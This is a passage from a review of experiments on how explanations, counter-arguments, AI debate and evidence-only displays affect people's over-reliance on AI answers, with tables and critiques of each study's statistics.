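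The table counts a judgement as agreement if it matched ChatGPT's verdict, even in groups that never saw the verdict.

| What people saw | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |

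Showing arguments for both sides, rather than a one-sided explanation, lowered agreement with wrong verdicts by 21 points and with right ones by 14, both statistically significant changes. With a model that is right 78% of the time, overall accuracy falls from about 76% to 69%. Showing both sides would improve accuracy only if the model were right less than 60% of the time.

It is also unclear how much the opposing argument contributed, because Si and colleagues removed the verdict at the same time. People who saw both sides had no answer to agree with, and that alone might lower agreement. The two groups scored almost the same on *d′*, which adjusts for people's general readiness to accept, with 0.74 for the one-sided explanation and 0.76 for both sides.

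When participants who saw both sides described how they had decided, they most often said they had picked the argument that seemed stronger (42% of responses). In another 27%, the two paragraphs supported the same conclusion. ChatGPT had sometimes failed to argue the side it was given, or had argued it absurdly. To refute a true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it pointed out that Neptune has 14. Readers can tell from such mistakes which side is weak, but newer models make fewer of them.

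### A second model that disagrees

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) used a second model to supply the reasons against the first model's answer. They asked 178 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from the first model, which was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. One group saw the first model's prediction with the words that supported it highlighted. Another group also saw the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it.

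People who saw the second model agreed with fewer of the first model's wrong predictions, and their accuracy was not significantly lower. Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that people had not simply become more sceptical of everything, but general scepticism could also have produced this result. If people had agreed 15 percentage points less often with right and wrong predictions alike, their overall accuracy would have gained 6 points from the 8 wrong predictions and lost 9 from the 12 right ones. The net loss of 3 points would be hard to detect with about 45 people in each group.

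The researchers had also chosen only reviews on which the two models disagreed. The second model therefore disagreed with all 20 predictions, including the 12 that were right, so people could not tell from the disagreement alone which predictions to doubt.

A third group saw the words for and against a prediction according to a single model. This group agreed with significantly more wrong predictions than the people who saw two models disagree. So opposing evidence had less effect when it came from the same model, perhaps because people took disagreement between models as a warning.

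### Both sides of an exam answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran the test that comes closest to how people now use language models. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from the JEE Advanced, a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The graduates knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, four of them right, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

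There were five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Another saw the working the model had produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of that working. The last two saw arguments written after the answer. One of these groups saw only arguments for the answer, while the other saw reasons it might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
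|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they also accepted more right answers than people who saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues conclude that the two-sided explanation was the only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

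Their figures don't support the word "only". Discrimination was just as high with the full working, and every kind of explanation raised it. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation, though the differences were smaller.

The figures are also imprecise. The percentages for the answer alone and for the two-sided explanation match 96 judgements each, which makes the standard error of the difference between two of them about 7 points:

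√(0.469 × 0.531 / 96 + 0.542 × 0.458 / 96) ≈ 0.072

The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, which is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. It improved discrimination by 14.6 points, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly −5 to +34. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every judgement as independent when each person made eight of them. The experiment is encouraging, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

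The evidence comparing one-sided and two-sided explanations is stronger because the two experiments agree. In both, people who saw two sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the case in favour (21 points fewer in the experiment by Si and colleagues and 11 in the other). They also accepted fewer right answers (14 and 6 points fewer). The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers therefore widened by about 7 and 5 points. This suggests that seeing both sides makes people modestly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but has a larger effect in making them less willing to accept any answer.

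Two-sided explanations may harm people who already know the subject. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with a two-sided one. When they thought they could solve the problem with more time, they did better with the two-sided explanation, judging 64.0% correctly compared with 47.4% without an explanation. These subgroups are small, so the difference may not replicate, but it's plausible that reading a list of possible mistakes could lead someone to abandon a correct judgement.

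### Showing the case against at the right moment

If overtrust is the main danger, a system could show counter-explanations only to people who trust it too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors choosing between four diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems. On each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

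The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

GPT-4o wrote the counter-explanations. It had to state that it believed the answer, then give one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. Some reasons named other possible answers, and others described specific circumstances in which the answer would be wrong. These circumstances are close to falsifying conditions, but Srinivasan and Thomason did not test them separately from vaguer doubts.

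In one group, people saw a counter-explanation only when they had just rated their trust above 8. At those moments, over-reliance was 10–23% lower than in a group that never saw one, depending on the task and the AI. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by 19–36%, so people were not just rejecting more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Final accuracy also improved.

Another group saw a counter-explanation with every answer and benefited less. When the AI overstated its confidence, people in this group with high trust did worse than people who never saw a counter-explanation. The researchers suspect that people stop reading objections closely when every answer comes with one.

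Another possible reason is that the researchers compared people at moments of high trust, which may have involved different kinds of people in each group. Counter-explanations may lower trust, so anyone who still rates the AI above 8 after seeing one with every answer may be unusually trusting to begin with. This makes the harm from constant counter-explanations less certain than the benefit in the group that saw them occasionally, though the same problem affects both comparisons to some extent.

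A real system would also have trouble timing the reasons against an answer, because it would have to estimate the user's trust. In the experiment, people reported their trust after every decision, when they had just seen the correct answer and knew whether the AI was right. A property manager may not learn that a lease answer was wrong until months later. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier interactions, and none could reliably detect when it was high.

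### How much of the benefit comes from slowing people down?

Srinivasan and Thomason also found that people with high trust did better when they had to wait. The screen showed the AI's answer, asked people to consider it carefully, and blocked their final decision for 10 seconds. Although people received no new information, the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell, and accuracy rose.

A counter-explanation also takes time to read, so some of its benefit may come from the delay, but the experiment cannot show how much. The researchers tested the pause only on the science questions, with an AI whose confidence scores were accurate, while they tested counter-explanations on two tasks and with two kinds of AI. People who saw supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, but it is unclear from the paper whether people who saw counter-explanations did too. If they did,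 the wait may also have affected their results.

Other evidence suggests that delay can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who spent longer on their claims were hardly more accurate (a correlation of 0.10, and about zero for those who saw both sides). This is weak evidence because people may spend longer on claims they find hard. In the hotel review experiment, people who saw one model's evidence for and against its prediction had plenty to read, but they accepted more wrong predictions than those who saw two models disagree. So the content or source of the extra material made a difference.

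An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of the counter-explanation from the effect of waiting. Everyone would see the AI's answer, two groups with a counter-explanation and two with neutral text of the same length. One group in each pair would have to wait before deciding. If neutral text with a wait worked as well as the counter-explanation, designers could use the wait instead and avoid the risk of showing a misleading objection.

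A pause can only help people use what they already know or can see. Another 10 seconds may help a doctor notice a symptom that doesn't fit the diagnosis, but it won't help a manager check an answer about a lease against an amendment in a folder they haven't opened.

### One advocate or two

Researchers who study how people could supervise very capable AI have compared one-sided and two-sided argument in more interactive experiments. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer the experimenters assign, and a judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and the judge chooses between them. The judge does the same job as a reviewer, but can often ask questions.

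*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate between two copies of GPT-4o with advice from a single copy, the consultant. Of the 68 participants, half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. Participants judged a claim about the disease, exchanged messages with the AI over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. The consultant was equally likely to defend the true or the false position.

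Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The paper's counts also show how often people accepted a consultant's position when it was right and when it was wrong. For debate, choosing the right answer counts in the table as accepting a right position, and choosing the wrong answer counts as accepting a wrong one.

| | Right positions accepted | Wrong positions accepted | Discrimination |
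|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 61.9% | 39.1% | 22.8 points |
| After consultancy | 83.9% | 62.6% | 21.3 points |
| Before debate | 63.2% | 36.8% | 26.4 points |
| After debate | 70.1% | 29.9% | 40.2 points |

The consultant raised acceptance of right positions by 22 points and of wrong positions by 23.5, so people were no better at telling them apart. After a debate, by contrast, people accepted more right positions and fewer wrong ones.

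Debate's advantage over consultancy was clearest for people with mainstream views. They switched from a correct initial judgement to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a consultant, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. Among sceptics, accuracy was only 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

This comparison favours debate because the consultant was wrong about half the time. If people reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 80% of the time, they would reach about 75% accuracy with it (0.8 × 83.9% + 0.2 × 37.4%) and 70% with a debate. On these figures, debate leads to better decisions overall only when the AI is right less than about 70% of the time. Even with the more accurate AI, people would accept more than twice as many wrong answers after consultancy as after a debate.

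A newer experiment found a similar but less clear result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. Each participant judged only one question. In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

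The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement could have come from people abandoning a wrong first impression and choosing more or less at random. With about 92 people in the group, its final score of 57.6% is about one and a half standard errors above chance and not clearly higher than the consultancy group's.

Two other groups in the experiment also read a debate before discussing it, either with other people or with language models. Across these groups and the main debate group, about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after reading and before any discussion, which is well above chance. This is better evidence for debate than Carro and colleagues' main comparison provides. However, only about 80 people saw the consultancy version, so its effect remains uncertain.

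### Why a fluent case against a right answer misleads

In a debate, one side is always wrong. Suppose a reviewer always sides with the argument that seems stronger, and that argument is right with probability *q*. The reviewer is then right with probability *q*, no matter how often the AI's original answer is right. Reading both sides this way is more accurate than accepting every answer unread only if *q* is greater than the AI's accuracy.

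Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the right side seems stronger 70% of the time. When the case against an answer seems stronger, the chance that the answer is nevertheless right is

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

So the reviewer should usually accept the answer even after finding the objection more convincing. This is hard because people tend to judge the two arguments in front of them and overlook how often the AI is right, which most reviewers don't know anyway.

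If a model argues equally well for both sides, *q* is 50% and the arguments don't help. A reviewer who was going to accept a right answer has an even chance of being talked out of it. Carro and colleagues saw something like this in one of the AI judges they tested. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, answered 72.3% of the questions correctly before the debates and 47.5% afterwards. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, presumably because it was better at identifying which side had the facts wrong.

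A false argument can look as strong as a true one. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, when he ranked fifth. The paragraph supporting the claim gave his rank as third and attributed this to Wikipedia, so it read just as well as the paragraph with the correct figure. Only someone who looked up the ranking could tell which was right.

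A case against a right answer can also mislead without containing anything false. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly, but the reasons against its answer included the possibility that someone had misapplied a symmetry rule or forgotten a factor of one half. People do make these mistakes, but the solution contained neither. An objection that clause 14 is vague about when the 60 days begin could mislead the property manager in the same way. A reader who can't judge how serious an objection is may count it against the answer regardless.

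Some of the objections in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment had the same weakness. For one child with a sore throat, the AI correctly suggested acute laryngitis. The counter-explanation noted that pain near the right tonsil might point to tonsillitis, which was not among the four diagnoses the doctor could choose. A doctor would probably see this at once, but someone without medical training might take the objection as a good reason to pick one of the other three.

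The researchers had instructed a model to write all these objections, to right and wrong answers alike, so the presence of an objection was no evidence of whether an answer was right. Safety engineers avoid this problem with defeaters by investigating each one before deciding how it affects the argument. A reviewer who receives a counter-explanation usually has to do that investigation alone.

### A critic that is free to agree

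An objection is more informative if the system raises one only when it has found a possible error. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. By the same calculation as for falsifying conditions, an answer the critic objects to has a 64% chance of being wrong, and an answer it doesn't object to has a 7.7% chance. The reviewer can therefore choose which answers to check most closely even before reading the objections.

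In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a critic of this kind with AI models as judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic then chose whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge saw only the first model's solution and argument. The first model defended its own solution rather than one assigned by the experimenters, so this baseline is fairer than the one in the experiments with people.

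Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic often gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program failed. When critics made mistakes, they mostly failed to object to wrong solutions. They seldom invented objections to right ones, which helps explain why the judges did not become too sceptical.

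In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that in both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to add, and the judge checked less. In a sample of its correct verdicts, one judge had worked through the solution itself 82% of the time after consultancy, but only 31% of the time after a debate, when it often just summarised what the critic had written. There were only five pairings and the two problems occurred together, so the data can't show which matters more.

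Longer arguments added almost nothing. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the first statement from each side reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. A designer could therefore get most of the benefit from a single independent critique, which is also quicker to read. Adding a second advocate for the solution did not help, at least on the programming problems, so the improvement did not come simply from using more computing power.

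A smaller experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, this time with people, had a similar feature. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, answered each science question ten times, and the system showed the most common answer. When a participant's trust was high, the system used one of the attempts that had reached the other answer as a counter-explanation. If all ten agreed, it showed no objection. Over-reliance at high trust was 42.4%, compared with 56.4% for people who never saw a counter-explanation. The researchers did not compare this with objections written on request, so it is unclear whether leaving some answers unchallenged made any difference.

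The results with AI judges come from code and logic puzzles, where a judge can test an objection by working through an example. People reviewing other kinds of answers may not be able to do that. For example, if a critic wrote only that a court might read clause 14 differently, the manager would have to decide how much to trust the critic, which is no easier than deciding how much to trust the original answer.

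## Is it better to show the evidence and withhold the verdict?

Withholding the verdict tends to reduce over-reliance, but people then miss more right answers, and their decisions do not reliably improve overall. Withholding it works best where the AI is often wrong. When the AI is nearly always right, people may do better if they see its answer.

### The case against recommending and defending

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says which decision is right, even when unsure, and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but hardly ever offers an opinion. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

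Miller argues that most explainable AI, like Bluster, recommends an answer and defends it, and that people tend to fixate on that answer. Even an explanation of why the AI preferred one answer to another covers only the strengths of its choice and the weaknesses of the alternative. A reviewer who disagrees gets little help in judging any other option.

In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the person picks a hypothesis and the system gives evidence for and against it. The system may first narrow the options. In one example, it highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven for a skin lesion. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's colour, position on the back and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then assess melanoma in the same way.

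Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on one explanation did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. This is a good argument for showing contrary evidence, but a weaker one for withholding a recommendation, because a recommendation could also serve as the conclusion to test.

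Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore. He accepts that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more mental effort. The audience may no longer prefer Prudence once they have to make that effort. In an earlier experiment that Miller cites, people least liked the designs that made them think hardest.

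### How to weigh a piece of evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind using weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *x*:

weight = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither. Because the weights are logarithms, a reviewer can add them instead of multiplying ratios.

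Suppose a third of the houses in a town sell for a high price, and a reviewer wants to know whether one house will. It is new, like 60% of high-priced houses and 15% of the others. It has no fireplace, like 30% of high-priced houses and 60% of the others.

| | Ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1/2 | −0.69 |
| New house | 0.60/0.15 = 4 | +1.39 |
| No fireplace | 0.30/0.60 = 1/2 | −0.69 |
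| Final odds | 1 | 0 |

The odds are now even, so the chance of a high price has risen from 33% to 50%. This sum is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once the price is known. If new houses rarely have fireplaces, the missing fireplace adds little evidence, so subtracting the full 0.69 would be a mistake.

A falsifying condition is the extreme case. If the tenant cannot have a right to leave once an amendment deletes clause 14, the probability of finding that amendment when the answer is right is zero. The amendment therefore has a weight of minus infinity, and no amount of supporting evidence can outweigh it.

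### Two tests with different results

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for and against that price. A second group saw only that evidence, and a third saw only the evidence about all three prices. The second and third groups had no prediction to accept, so the table shows how often people's answers matched the model's.

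| What people saw | Matched right predictions | Matched wrong predictions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with evidence about it | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 points |
| Evidence about the predicted price only | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 points |
| Evidence about all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 points |

Hiding the prediction lowered agreement with wrong predictions by about 20 points. Without evidence about the other two prices, it lowered agreement with right predictions even more. Adding that evidence recovered most of the loss. People who saw evidence about all three prices also gave better probability estimates than either of the other groups, and took no longer. However, nobody saw the prediction together with evidence about all three prices, so some of the improvement may come from the extra evidence rather than from hiding the prediction.

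*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In this experiment, 375 participants in Germany each judged four people. For each person, they saw 20 characteristics, such as age and education, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median. The AI would have been right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample. The score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

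| What people saw | Score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group is the closest to Miller's proposal, because its participants chose when to look at the evidence. It had the worst score, but the differences between groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.154). With only four judgements per person, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

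Only 63% of the people in that group opened the evidence in every round, which is the problem Miller had anticipated. The task may also have been a poor fit for evaluative AI. It had just two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and a reviewer gained nothing by exploring alternatives.

Another finding suggests that people can defer to an AI even when they see no verdict. When asked how they had decided, people without AI mentioned 3.1 of the characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 or 1.7 for those who saw evidence but no estimate.

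### Checking facts with quotations

The most detailed test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. They had also trained an AI to make the same judgment. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained how they bore on each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority.

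Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than unaided people. Jain and colleagues used these 280 sentences to test nine ways of displaying the AI's work against giving people no help.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall |
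|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Jain and colleagues also give 69.3% as the overall accuracy without help, which would make the gain from quotations 4 points instead of 6. But only 67.3% fits their separate results for right and wrong verdicts.

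Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but it also led people to accept many more of the AI's mistakes. Discrimination was about 33 points without help, 43 with quotations and 31 with everything in the last row. This fits Fok and Weld's thesis that explanations help by letting people verify an answer, since a reader can compare a quotation with the sentence.

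Other displays made less difference. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone, so the AI's choice of quotations may have mattered. It was 64.9% with two opposing arguments, which was not reliably different from accuracy with no help. Those arguments were twice as long as any other display, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

The harm from verdicts with reasoning is better supported than the benefit of quotations. When the AI was wrong, the drop in accuracy from verdicts with reasoning was far too large to put down to chance (*p* < 0.001). The overall gain from quotations had a *p*-value of 0.023, which misses the threshold of about 0.006 that a strict correction for comparing nine displays would require.

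The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool judged 74.1% of these sentences correctly without help. Quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and the full display, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. By then, people may have learned to find good sources themselves.

Participants' practice also complicates the paper's main result. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and used people's majority vote for the rest. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 91.3% when people had quotations and 89.3% when they had no help. But the unaided judgements came from an earlier round, when people had less experience. In the later round, accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% with no help.

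### Showing the evidence beside the verdict

Withholding the verdict may be unnecessary if reviewers can easily read the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and two source documents that opened in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw no explanation, another saw one that linked the verdict to passages in the documents, and a third saw one that described what had made the AI more or less certain.

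| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Discrimination | 37.3 points | 36.6 points | 39.3 points |

None of the differences between the groups was reliable. Explanations tied to visible evidence did not clearly increase over-reliance, unlike many of the justifications in earlier experiments. People also read much more of the evidence than in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, where most never clicked a link. Here, 64% opened both documents for every claim, probably because they did not have to leave the page.

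The experiment cannot show that the documents prevented over-reliance, because every group had them. People could also decline a verdict without saying it was wrong, which may have made them more willing to decline. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. Of the people who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that got one.

An early trial of the experiment suggests why the verdict mattered less than usual. When Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, some simply read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers had to change the question to get people to consider the AI's verdict. A reviewer hardly needs a verdict when two short documents settle the matter, but a manager with a 90-page lease and a folder of amendments is more likely to need one.

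### Who chooses the evidence?

A system that withholds its verdict can still mislead a reviewer through the evidence it shows. In a follow-up experiment by Le and colleagues, every piece of evidence about one house favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence about all three prices chose medium, but the correct answer was high. The weights given to the evidence came from the same model that had made the wrong prediction, so hiding the prediction did not remove the error.

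Selection makes this worse, as it does when a system chooses its own falsifying conditions. Suppose five documents bear on an answer, and each has a 60% chance of supporting it if it is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. If a reviewer picks a document at random and it supports the answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, a weight of 0.41. If the system searches all five and shows one that supports the answer, the ratio is much closer to 1:

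(1 − 0.4⁵) / (1 − 0.6⁵) = 0.990 / 0.922 ≈ 1.07

The weight is now only 0.07, because even a wrong answer usually has at least one supporting document. The reviewer reads the same page in both cases, so they cannot tell from the page how the system chose it.

Warren and colleagues warn that quotations taken out of context could be very persuasive, especially if the documents are long. They left out the names of their sources, and some people then treated statistics as a sign of reliability. Evaluative AI offers some protection because it is supposed to show evidence against each option too. The display that Jain and colleagues used also listed every search the AI had made, and a manager who saw such a list could notice that the system had never looked for amendments.

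### The extra work

People who have to weigh evidence often take longer to decide. In Kornowicz's experiment, evidence added 10 to 16 seconds to a decision that took 41 seconds without it. Every form of help in the study by Jain and colleagues slowed people down. Le and colleagues found no difference in time, but all three of their groups had evidence to read.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for a benefit that accuracy scores might miss. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. An AI that was right 70% of the time helped some of them. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

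Recommendations did change how much evidence people required before they reported a theme. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

where the two rates are here the shares of real and absent themes that people reported. A value of zero means no leaning either way. People without AI were very cautious, at about 1.16. A recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Without a recommendation, the fall was only 0.09, which could be due to chance.

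Suppose, for example, that *d′*, people's ability to tell real themes from absent ones, is 1. At a threshold of 1.16, they would report 25% of the real themes and 5% of the absent ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise these figures to 37% and 9%. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, and it would be serious for an analyst deciding whom to accuse of a crime. But unaided people missed most of the real themes, so the same shift might be welcome in a task such as screening for disease.

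### What is lost when a good recommendation is hidden

In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied the AI's role and its accuracy. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people did correctly about 80% of the time without help. Each person answered, received help from the AI, and answered again. As a recommender, the AI named a category and highlighted words for and against it. As an analyser, it highlighted words for and against every category and marked two categories as likely. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only words against the person's own answer, even when it agreed with that answer.

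People were most accurate with recommendations when the AI was right 90% of the time. With an AI that was right 65% of the time, they tended to be most accurate when it acted as an analyser, but they were reliably more accurate only in comparison with the devil's advocate. The analyser also reduced over-reliance on the weaker AI compared with the recommender. Each group had only about 23 people, and the two AIs were different models, so the quality of their highlighted words may also have differed.

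Other results suggest how accurate an AI might need to be before showing its verdict works better than withholding it. In the house-price experiment, hiding the prediction reduced agreement with right predictions by 6.6 points and with wrong ones by 20.6 points. If everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right price, hiding it would improve people's accuracy only when the model was right less than about 76% of the time. A similar calculation for the DeepMind experiment suggests that verdicts with reasoning work better than quotations when the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. Both calculations assume that people would react the same way to a more accurate AI, so the similarity of the two figures may be a coincidence.

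Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Suppose an AI judges 900 of 1,000 sentences correctly, and people react as they did in the DeepMind experiment.

| What people see | Wrong verdicts accepted | Right verdicts rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | 36 | 186 | 222 |
| The same with reasoning and verdicts | 55 | 126 | 181 |

Showing the verdicts leads to fewer errors overall, but people accept more of the AI's mistakes. Showing only the quotations is still better if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. However, this AI is so accurate that accepting every verdict unread would produce only 100 errors, which is why Jain and colleagues gave people only the sentences on which the AI was unsure.

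Recommendations may also be more valuable under time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians were given 12 simulated cases of badly injured children and limited time to decide on treatments such as a blood transfusion. They made more correct decisions when AI gave them a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not reliably improve their decisions. However, the two formats did not differ reliably from each other, so the study does not show that adding the recommendation improved decisions.

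In that study, the recommendation appeared at the end of each case, after many clinicians had formed a view. A designer can therefore delay a verdict instead of withholding it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a Norwegian hospital for 18 months as it tested an AI that predicts the risk of cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment, and they came to trust the system when they could compare its predictions with their own assessments. The test covered only nine infants and did not measure whether the clinicians caught errors. Delay also has a drawback, since Berger and colleagues found that people who have already chosen an answer often ignore good advice.
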